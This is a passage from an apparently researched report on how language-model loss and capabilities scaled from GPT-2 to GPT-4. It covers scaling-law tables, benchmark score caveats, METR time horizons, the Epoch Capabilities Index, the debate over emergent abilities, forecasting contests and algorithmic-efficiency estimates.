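The table below uses the corrected constants to show the lowest loss the formula predicts for each amount of compute.

| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 9 billion | 180 billion | 2.14 | |
| 10²³ | 29 billion | 570 billion | 2.03 | 0.11 |
| 10²⁴ | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 1.96 | 0.07 |
| 10²⁵ | 310 billion | 5.3 trillion | 1.91 | 0.05 |
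| 10²⁶ | 1 trillion | 16 trillion | 1.88 | 0.03 |

Each row of the table uses ten times as much compute as the one before but brings a smaller improvement, because the part of the loss above *E* shrinks by about a third with each row. The 2020 law also predicts smaller and smaller improvements, but it has no *E*, so its predicted loss can fall towards zero. The whole table is an extrapolation, because almost all of the Chinchilla experiments used 3 × 10²¹ FLOP or less.

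The rate of decline varies between studies. The corrected formula implies that the loss above *E* falls as *C*^−0.178. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) derives an exponent of one sixth (0.167) from theory and finds that the Chinchilla data agree with it. But Porian and colleagues measured about 0.1, and Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093. At an exponent of 0.1, ten times the compute removes about a fifth of the loss above *E*. These studies used different text and divided it into tokens differently, which may account for some of the difference.

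Training compute grew from 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. For that growth, the corrected formula predicts a fall in loss from 2.20 to 1.90, which is a 14% drop but removes almost four fifths of the part above *E*. This is a rough estimate of what compute alone might have done, because it applies to two hypothetical models with the best split, the same methods and fresh text throughout. GPT-2 reused its text, and GPT-4's split is unknown.

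### What a fall in loss is worth

The formula doesn't show what a model can do at each level of loss, so it can't be used to judge whether 0.30 is a lot or a little. OpenAI used a similar curve to forecast GPT-4's loss, but a loss forecast doesn't predict exam results. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that a smooth improvement in loss could hide abrupt changes in ability. They also suggested that the distance from the floor may be the more meaningful quantity, in which case small falls near the floor could matter a great deal. Nobody knows exactly where the floor is. The original fit put it at 1.69 and the corrected fit at 1.82, a difference larger than the whole predicted improvement from 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

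A fall in loss is hard to interpret partly because loss is an average over every token, including the many that are easy to guess. A fall of 0.016 could mean that the model gives every correct token 1.6% more probability, or that it makes one correct token in a hundred five times as likely and leaves the rest unchanged. If those tokens are the answers to sums or the names of drugs, the second model is far more useful than the first, even though both have the same loss.

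The corrected formula gives Gopher and Chinchilla losses only about 0.03 apart, but the gap between their scores varies widely from test to test. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, both scored 81.8%. Chinchilla led by 1.6 points on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, and by 10.7 points on a set of reading-comprehension questions from high-school exams. Its average on MMLU was 7.6 points higher, but it did worse than Gopher in college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios.

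## How was the gain in capability from GPT-2 to GPT-4 measured?

Researchers measure capability by giving models tests, because loss doesn't show what a model can do. Few tests cover every generation from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and testers changed the conditions over that period. The scores clearly show that the overall gain was large, but they are weaker evidence of how much each generation improved on the last.

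### The scores and the conditions behind them

The percentages in the table show the share of problems a model solved. The percentiles rank a model among human candidates, and a dash marks a missing score.

| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (guessing earns 25%) | 32.4%, after fine-tuning | 43.9%, five worked examples | 70.0%, five worked examples | 86.4%, five worked examples |
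| MATH | 6.9%, after extra training on mathematics | 5.2%, a few worked examples | – | – |
| HumanEval | – | 0% | 48.1%, no worked examples | 67.0%, no worked examples |
| US bar exam | – | – | 213 of 400, about 10th percentile | 298 of 400, about 90th percentile |
| LSAT (law-school entry) | – | – | 149, about 40th percentile | 163, about 88th percentile |
| GRE Quantitative (graduate-school entry) | – | – | 147 of 170, about 25th percentile | 163 of 170, about 80th percentile |
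| AP English Literature (high school) | – | – | 2 of 5, 8th to 22nd percentile | 2 of 5, 8th to 22nd percentile |

MMLU, the set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, is the only test in the table with a score for every model. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced its 15,908 four-option questions, many taken from free practice material for university and professional exams. Crowd workers with no special knowledge got 34.5% right. The researchers estimated, partly by educated guess, that experts in each subject would average about 90%.

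GPT-2's score isn't comparable with the others. Before the test, Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, training it further on questions of the same kind, including about 1,800 from MMLU itself. They gave GPT-3 no extra training and instead put five solved questions in each prompt. Under these conditions, a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, almost nine times the size of GPT-2, scored only 26.0%. GPT-2 would therefore probably have scored close to 25%, and the table understates the gain from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

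The MATH results are even more misleading. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a dataset of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. A model must produce the exact answer, so guessing earns almost nothing. GPT-2 beat GPT-3 on these problems, but only because the team had first trained GPT-2 on 23 gigabytes of mathematics exercises. OpenAI's interface didn't allow them to do the same with GPT-3. Both scores were very low by human standards. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

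Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks, and found that GPT-3 solved none of them. To solve a task, the model's code must pass every test case that comes with it. *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (2024) explains that the usual measure counts a task as solved if any of *k* attempts passes. Testers choose *k*, so scores with different values of *k* aren't comparable.

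The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested the pre-trained version of GPT-4 on benchmarks such as MMLU and the post-trained version on exams. It didn't train either version specifically for the exams.

The exam results look dramatic partly because percentiles measure rank. GPT-4's bar exam score was 40% higher than GPT-3.5's, which raised it from about the 10th percentile to the 90th because most human candidates score between the two. GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on some other exams. Both models got 2 out of 5 in AP English Literature and the same mark in GRE Writing. On the AMC 10, a school mathematics competition, GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 and GPT-3.5 scored 36.

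### Why the scores can mislead

A test can't distinguish between models that are all too weak for it. Three versions of GPT-3, with 2.7 billion to 13 billion parameters, scored between 24.9% and 26.0% on MMLU, about what random guessing would give, although larger models predict text better. Guessing also narrows the gap between the scores of weak and strong models. If each model picked one of the four options at random whenever it couldn't answer a question, GPT-3 could answer about 25% of the questions without guessing, GPT-3.5 60% and GPT-4 82%. By this estimate GPT-4 could answer more than three times as many questions as GPT-3, although its raw score was only about twice as high.

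Very low scores are also a poor basis for forecasts. In 2021 the MATH team extended the shallow trend in their results and calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to solve 40% of the problems. Models of ordinary size have since solved more than 40%.

When a model's score is already close to the maximum, even a large improvement adds only a few points. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the score on HellaSwag rose by about 10 points, from 85.5% to 95.3%, while the score on MMLU rose by 16. MMLU therefore shows the larger gain in points, but HellaSwag shows the larger reduction in errors, because the share of wrong answers fell by a factor of 3.1 on HellaSwag and 2.2 on MMLU. A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates models.

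Faulty questions lower the highest score a model can get. If 5% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, even a perfect model will score only about 95%. Faults can be common in more complicated tests. METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems carry out tasks on their own, started with 170 tasks. It later removed 15 and revised 53, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Some had confusing instructions or scoring errors, and others let a model pass without doing the task.

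Test questions and their answers can also leak into the training text. OpenAI found some of the exam questions in GPT-4's training data, so it rescored each exam without them and reported the lower of the two results. It also found that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, had got in by accident, so it left that benchmark out of its results.

Outsiders have had to rely on indirect checks for leakage. If GPT-3 had memorised MMLU, it should have predicted the wording of the memorised questions easily and answered them well. Instead, the MMLU team found that accuracy tended to be lower in subjects where the wording was more predictable. This is evidence against exact copies in GPT-3's training data, but it doesn't cover later models. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) tested Codex, OpenAI's programming model, but could not rule out leakage because OpenAI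 hadn't disclosed the training data. OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's training data either. By GPT-4's release, MMLU had been public for two and a half years and HumanEval for 20 months. The questions had more time to get into later models' training data, so any undetected leakage probably exaggerates the trend.

Scores also depend on the prompt. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU with five worked examples in the prompt and about 37.7% with none. Using the same prompt for every model doesn't fully make the comparison fair, because a prompt that helps one generation can harm another. In the 2021 MATH experiments, having models write out a solution before the answer lowered their accuracy. By 2023, OpenAI was using that kind of prompt to get GPT-4's best result on GSM-8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

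GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM-8K and GPT-3.5 scored 57.1%, but OpenAI reports step-by-step prompting only for GPT-4. GPT-4's pre-training data also included part of the GSM-8K training set, whose questions are similar to the test questions but not the same. The 35-point gain therefore reflects the different prompt and the training on similar questions as well as a better model.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index: linking tests that overlap

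A test easy enough to separate GPT-2 from GPT-3 is too easy for GPT-4, so measuring the whole period on one scale requires combining tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a method for doing this, which Epoch AI uses in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*)

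*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, α is large, and a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most questions to passing most of them.

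Suppose an old model has taken only an easy test, a new model only a hard one, and a third model both. For simplicity, both tests have a slope of 1, and the easy test has a difficulty of 0.

| | Easy test (difficulty 0) | Hard test (difficulty 2) | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 27% | not taken; predicted 5% | −1 |
| Middle model | 73% | 27% | 1 |
| New model | not taken; predicted 95% | 73% | 3 |

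With a slope of 1, a model that scores 27% has a capability one unit below the test's difficulty, and a model that scores 73% has a capability one unit above it. From their scores on the easy test, the old model's capability is therefore −1 and the middle model's is 1. The middle model scored 27% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 2. The new model scored 73% on the hard test, so its capability is 3, four units above the old model's, even though the two never took the same test.

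The result depends heavily on the slopes. If the hard test had a slope of 2, the same scores would put the new model only one unit above the middle one instead of two. The slope can't be estimated from two scores, so the method needs many models on each benchmark and many benchmarks for each model. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. A program searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores.

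The scale's zero point and unit are a matter of choice, as with temperature. Ho and colleagues set them by giving WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published ECI uses different units. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, for which the formula predicts a WinoGrande score of 83%. OpenAI reported 87.5%.

The method is better suited to measuring progress after GPT-4 than the gain from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Ho and colleagues list example capabilities for 17 models, none of them older than GPT-4. Extending the scale back to GPT-2 would require results from intermediate models on both the old tests and the new ones. The basic formula also allows scores to fall to zero, which is wrong for multiple-choice tests because guessing gets some answers right. This error matters most for weak models.

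A single number also hides differences in what models are good at. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models often did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The units have no everyday meaning either, so a gap of half a unit shows that one model is better than another, but not what extra work it can do.

### METR's time horizon: measuring tasks in human time

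METR measures capability in an everyday unit, time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model works on it.

The original version used 170 tasks, most of them in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The 66 shortest, such as picking out which of four files probably contains a password, each take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 97 take from about a minute to 30 hours, and the remaining seven are research problems set at eight hours each.

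METR paid contractors to attempt the longer tasks while a program timed them, and its own staff did the shortest ones. It usually set a task's length to the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 10 and 40 minutes give a length of 20 minutes. It left out attempts where people gave up or failed, which probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are.

The models then attempted the same tasks. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

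probability of success = σ(β × (ln *h* − ln *t*))

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is 50%. The team found that 80% horizons were typically about five times shorter than 50% horizons. A model with a 50% horizon of 4 minutes would succeed 80% of the time on 48-second tasks and 20% of the time on 20-minute tasks.

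The horizons of the three oldest models in the table are METR's original estimates, as listed on the web page *AI Doubling Rate*. The middle columns give average success rates from the original study.

| Model tested | Tasks of up to 30 seconds | Tasks of 1 minute to 30 hours | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40% | assumed to be 0% | 2.4 seconds |
| davinci-002, in place of GPT-3 | 65% | 0% | 8.9 seconds |
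| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, in place of GPT-3.5 | 95% | 1% | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 98% | 23% | 3.5 minutes (originally 5.4) |

In January 2026 METR expanded the set to 228 tasks, and its estimate for GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, with an interval of 1.6 to 6.9. It ran GPT-4 on its old testing software both times, so the change comes from the tasks and from chance. It didn't retest the three older models because they would have needed a different set-up. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, the horizon grew about 90-fold on the latest figures and 135-fold on the original ones, doubling roughly every seven or eight months in both cases.

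The early values are the least certain. GPT-2 can read only a short text at a time, so it could not attempt the longer tasks, and Kwa and colleagues gave it zeros on them. Some of the short tasks are multiple-choice, and the fitted curve does not correct for lucky guesses, which affects GPT-2 and GPT-3. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) later added such a correction for other tests. In place of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, METR used models that OpenAI introduced in 2023, but plotted them at the original models' release dates.

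Most of the short tasks in the original set take people 2 to 15 seconds, and most of the longer ones take more than 4 minutes. The estimated horizons of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both fall between these ranges, where the set had few tasks to test the models on.

Doubling a model's time horizon doesn't always reflect the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that tasks get harder for a model by the same amount each time the time people need doubles. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but that the assumption holds fairly well elsewhere. One reason may be that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people in METR's recordings spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

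Most of the gain from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was at time horizons below 2 minutes, so this finding hardly changes it. GPT-4's exact position is uncertain, though, because a small change in its success rate in the flat region changes its estimated horizon a lot. METR's 2026 revision cut the estimate for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4 at about 4 minutes.

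Ho and colleagues also found a close relationship between their capability scores and METR's time horizons. An increase of one unit in the score corresponds to a time horizon about 40 times longer. Their conversion gives GPT-4 a horizon of 3.8 minutes, although they may have used GPT-4's measured horizon to fit the conversion.

The time horizon covers only a narrow range of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that horizons for all economically valuable tasks probably differ by several orders of magnitude. The time a task takes a human is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives simple spatial problems as an example of this mismatch.

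METR's tasks also have clear instructions and a program that scores the result, while real work is often messier. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks for 16 complications, such as a limited resource or an unfamiliar situation. After accounting for task length, each extra complication lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. The human times also come from newcomers. On a few real problems from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, so a task that takes a contractor 4 minutes could take an experienced colleague less than a minute.

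### From preschooler to high-schooler

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner uses a more intuitive scale, comparing GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. The comparison conveys how different the models felt to use, and test scores also show that each was much more capable than the last. But the scale is an analogy, because the ages don't come from a test that both children and models took.

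The models' abilities also don't develop in the order that children's do, so their scores don't match those of any school year. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 47.4% in college medicine and 35.0% in college mathematics, but only 29.9% in elementary mathematics. GPT-4 reached about the 99th percentile on the verbal section of the GRE, an exam for university graduates, but was below the 5th percentile in competitive programming.

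A high-schooler can also spend an afternoon on a project, notice mistakes and remember what worked. GPT-4 failed most tasks that take a person more than a few minutes, and it doesn't learn from experience after training. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failed attempts by the November 2023 version and found that in more than a third of them, the model had kept repeating an action that didn't work.

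The school-age analogy is least reliable for measuring the size of the gain, because years of schooling aren't equal units of ability. Aschenbrenner uses it to suggest what another jump of the same size would bring, but it doesn't show whether going from preschool to elementary school is a larger step than going from elementary school to high school, or how much compute either step corresponds to.

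## Did new abilities appear suddenly, and were they predictable?

Loss falls smoothly as training compute grows, but scores on particular tasks often don't rise smoothly. On some tests, models of many sizes do no better than guessing, and then a somewhat larger one does well. Researchers disagree about whether these jumps are real changes in the models or a result of how the tests are scored. If the jumps are real, forecasts based on smaller models will miss them.

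### Abilities that seem to switch on

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. One of its examples is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply with the 13-billion-parameter version, at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. That is about six times GPT-2's compute and a fourteenth of the full GPT-3's. Google's LaMDA models improved sharply only at about 10²³ FLOP.

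When a model has had too little training compute for a task, its failure can mislead researchers about what it needs. Word in Context tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one worked example in the prompt, neither GPT-3 nor Chinchilla did better than guessing. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's design was the problem and suggested a network that reads text in both directions. PaLM still read text in one direction but used eight times GPT-3's compute, and it scored above chance.

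The amount of compute needed for an ability to appear also varies between models. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA model scored near chance, while a smaller version of PaLM did better with less compute than either. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* suggests that better training data and changes in design may explain this. A new ability therefore doesn't prove that extra compute produced it.

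### How all-or-nothing marking creates jumps

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many jumps in ability come from how answers are scored. Suppose a five-token answer earns credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵.

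| Chance of getting each token right | Average wrong tokens per answer | Answers fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 77% |

The chance of getting a token right rises by 0.3 from the first row to the second, and by another 0.3 from the second to the third. The first increase adds 3 points to the score and the second adds 30. The weakest model would almost certainly score zero on a test with 100 questions, so the test would not show its progress up to that point.

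Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the scoring method made abilities appear suddenly, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of fully correct answers, the same outputs showed steady improvement with model size. When they still required fully correct answers but added many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also made image-recognition networks that had improved steadily seem to gain an ability suddenly, by giving credit only for labelling several images in a row correctly.

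Multiple-choice tests are all-or-nothing too, because a model gets the point only if it gives the right option the highest probability. Raising that probability from 20% to 30% doesn't change the score if another option has 35%. The Brier score gives partial credit by measuring the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. Under this score, the jumps that Schaeffer and colleagues examined in LaMDA disappeared.

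They also found that over 92% of the jumps other researchers had listed on BIG-Bench appeared under multiple-choice or exact-match marking. That may be partly because these two kinds of marking are common, so the experiments that marked the same outputs in different ways are stronger evidence. *p*⁵ is only an approximation because real errors aren't independent. The paper doesn't claim that sudden abilities are impossible.

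*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* had already raised part of this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, it found that loss improved even in models too small to score above chance, but the loss didn't show at what size scores would start to rise. A smoother measure can also hide what matters to a user. An answer to a sum with four correct digits out of five is still wrong, so strict marking seems the better guide to usefulness there. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly under strict marking but gradually under finer marking.

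### Jumps that remain under finer marking

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found jumps that partial credit did not remove. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, they compared models' pre-training loss with their scores on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar set of exam questions in Chinese. Accuracy, the probability of the right option and the Brier score all began to improve only after the loss had fallen below a certain level.

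Chance may explain some of these jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, separating models that could do the longer sums from those that couldn't. The clusters remained when the team scored the models by loss.

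The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size. A developer who trains only one model of each size could still see a sudden jump, because one run may fail and the run at the next size may succeed. Zhao and colleagues found similar clusters of scores on MMLU after resetting the last layers of a 500-million-parameter language model in 80 different ways and training it further. Some versions never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so they scored near zero regardless of what they knew. A model three times the size learned the format every time. Nobody has trained GPT-3 hundreds of times, so we don't know whether its jumps came from this kind of variation between runs.

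By 2026 the evidence supported parts of both positions. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier studies that better measures remove some irregular behaviour but not all of it. They also report that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if the models differ in size or design. This holds even for abilities that nobody could have predicted. The finding supports the idea of effective compute. If a better network design reaches a given loss with a third of the compute, the model should have the abilities that go with that loss. The argument doesn't cover better training data, because the finding holds only when the data stay the same.

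### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, the company successfully predicted the model's final loss. It fitted a power law with a constant floor to smaller runs, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. If GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the largest of these runs used about half as much compute as GPT-2. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results from that run. It measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data.

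OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would pass problems from HumanEval, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. OpenAI extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate, a measure on which going from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as going from 10% to 100%. This makes progress visible even at very low pass rates, as long as small models solve a problem at least occasionally.

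OpenAI left out the 15 hardest of the 164 HumanEval coding problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The curve it published for the third-easiest group accurately predicted GPT-4's result. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. On individual problems, performance sometimes fell as models grew.

Some abilities remained hard to predict. OpenAI's example is Hindsight Neglect, a task from a contest to find tests on which larger models do worse. The prompt describes a bet and its result, then asks whether taking the bet was a good decision. Someone might accept a 90% chance of losing $100 for a 10% chance of winning $10, and happen to win. The bet was still bad, but in every worked example in the prompt, good bets win and bad bets lose. OpenAI's earlier models did worse as they grew, perhaps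 because larger models were better at picking up this misleading pattern. GPT-4 reversed the trend and answered almost every question correctly, so a forecast based on the earlier models would have been wrong even about whether performance would rise or fall.

### What outsiders predicted

In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt, whose group had helped create MATH and MMLU, started a contest to forecast progress on four benchmarks. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score that any system would reach by 30 June 2022. Steinhardt (2022) reviewed the results in *AI forecasting one year in*.

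| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |

Both results were far outside the range the forecasters thought likely. Steinhardt had expected the forecasts to be too optimistic. The record on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began, and he was surprised that the forecasters expected more than 50% by 2025. They did overestimate progress on a third benchmark, which tests whether image classifiers can withstand deliberate attempts to fool them.

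Hypermind limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which may account for part of the miss on MMLU. That limit can't explain the miss on MATH as easily. Steinhardt had also paid a separate group, Samotsvety, to forecast MATH scores without the limit, and they gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026.

The MATH result came from Google's Minerva, which was published on the day the forecasts were due to be judged. A day earlier the record was about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Minerva was a version of PaLM with extra training on mathematical text. It wrote 64 solutions to each problem, and the team took the most common final answer. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced Minerva, reports a score of 33.6% with one solution per problem. Even the version with 8 billion parameters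 scored 14.1% the same way, already above the forecast. Much of the surprise therefore came from extra training and voting among answers, which a forecast based only on larger models would not have accounted for.

A change of method also explains much of the forecast's error on MMLU. Chinchilla held the record, scoring about 10 points above the forecast. Between 7 and 8 of those points came from the changes DeepMind had made since Gopher, mainly training a smaller model on more text with the same compute.

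Forecasters did better the following year, when they knew about Minerva. In July 2022 Steinhardt and the forecasting site Metaculus published predictions for June 2023. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the best scores, 69.6% on MATH and GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU, were both close to the middle of his predicted ranges. Metaculus did slightly better, but Hypermind's forecasters again predicted much too low a score on MMLU.

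Many forecasters in a larger 2022 tournament also underestimated progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, people with strong forecasting records gave only a 9.3% chance to the score later reached on MATH and a 7.2% chance to the one later reached on MMLU. Experts in the field gave them chances of 21.4% and 25%.

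One outsider used scaling laws to predict that GPT-4 would score 79.4% on MMLU. It actually scored 86.4%, according to *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4*. The forecast assumed that scores rise in proportion to the fall in loss and that GPT-4 contained no major advance in algorithms. Either assumption could have caused the error, so the extra 7 points aren't necessarily due to better methods.

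### Loss, average scores and single abilities

Average scores over many tasks are much easier to predict than scores on individual tasks. Epoch AI tested this in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* by fitting curves to smaller models and predicting the scores of models with ten times the compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on a set of hard BIG-Bench tasks, but 18 points for individual tasks.

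Errors on different tasks partly cancel when researchers average them. If the errors were independent, averaging 20 tasks would reduce an 18-point error to about 4 points. The actual error was 6 points, which suggests that some errors are shared, as they would be if a better training method improved many tasks at once. Loss is an average over far more token predictions, which helps explain why it is the most predictable of the three.

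Past gains on a single task are a poor predictor of the next gain. *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 forum post, compared three sizes of PaLM across many tasks. A task's improvement from the small to the medium model explained only 4% of the variation in its improvement from the medium to the large one. Noise makes the gains look less predictable than they are, because if the medium model scores high on a task by chance, the first gain looks larger and the second smaller.

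*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), which used more models per task, also found many irregular trends. Of the 46 tasks it re-examined, only 18 showed smooth, predictable improvement. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped, or showed no clear trend. Details of the experimental set-up also affected the trends. One common-sense test gave an irregular curve in one group's experiments but a smooth one in another's, where the questions had a different number of answer options.

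Researchers at Apple are more optimistic. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predict the share of correct answers, *Q*, directly from training compute *C*, after correcting multiple-choice scores for guessing:

−ln *Q* = *A*/*C*^α

*A* and α are constants fitted to each test. If each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln *Q*, a model that starts at 1% would reach 10%, 32%, 56% and 75% after four such increases, so a smooth law can produce what looks like a sudden jump. Across 12 benchmarks, the formula predicted scores to within 2 points on average for models with up to 6.7 times more compute. But the team fitted it only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, so each forecast began after the ability had started to appear.

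Task-specific measures can also improve forecasts. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) used early data from one training run to predict HellaSwag accuracy about 18 times further into the run. A forecast based on loss missed by 9 points, while one based on expert solutions to the task missed by 0.3 points.

The range over which a forecast is reliable also depends on what it extrapolates from. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) finds that forecasts of pass rates from compute, or from parameters and tokens, are stable only over roughly 1.5 to 2.5 orders of magnitude, while forecasts from the probability a model assigns to reference solutions are stable over about five. GPT-4 took about 3.7 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-2. Experiments at GPT-2's scale were enough to forecast GPT-4's loss, but forecasts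 of its pass rates from compute alone would have been less reliable.

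## How fast did algorithms improve, judging by the historical record?

Scaling laws describe how a model improves with more compute when the training method stays the same. But methods also improved between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Researchers can measure that improvement by comparing how much compute models from different years needed to reach the same performance.

According to the best-known historical estimate, the compute a language model needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. The estimate rests on assumptions that are hard to check, and the true rate could be much slower or faster.

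### Image recognition: matching AlexNet with less compute

Researchers first made this kind of estimate for image recognition, where developers had for years used the same test, based on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet. In 2012, the results of a neural network called AlexNet on ImageNet set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, calculated how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, which had the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of images.

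By 2019 a network called EfficientNet could do this with 44 times less compute. It needed 22 times fewer passes over the training images and half as much arithmetic per pass. A 44-fold fall in seven years means the compute needed halved about every 16 months.

The result depends on details of the comparison. AlexNet was already within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. The rate also differs between tasks. In translation, Hernandez and Brown found that the Transformer matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, so the compute needed halved every six months.

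This method also leaves out the progress that first makes a level of performance possible. No earlier system had matched AlexNet, so nobody knows how much compute the older methods would have needed to match it. For this reason, Hernandez and Brown think the figure of 44 may greatly understate progress.

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) extended the approach so that it no longer depends on one target. Using an extended version of a collection of 124 networks, they fitted a formula that predicts a network's accuracy from its training compute, number of training images and publication year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

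Their estimates also depended heavily on the target accuracy. They estimated a halving time of 7.7 months for a network that labels 60% of images correctly on its first guess, slightly below AlexNet's level, and 0.67 months for one that labels 88% correctly. Old methods would need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, if they could reach it at all, so the saving from newer methods looks huge.

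One weakness of a formula like this is that it assumes better algorithms can replace compute in any proportion. In the discussion under *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a forum post about the study, the researchers acknowledge that they did not infer this assumption from the data.

### Adding the date to a scaling law

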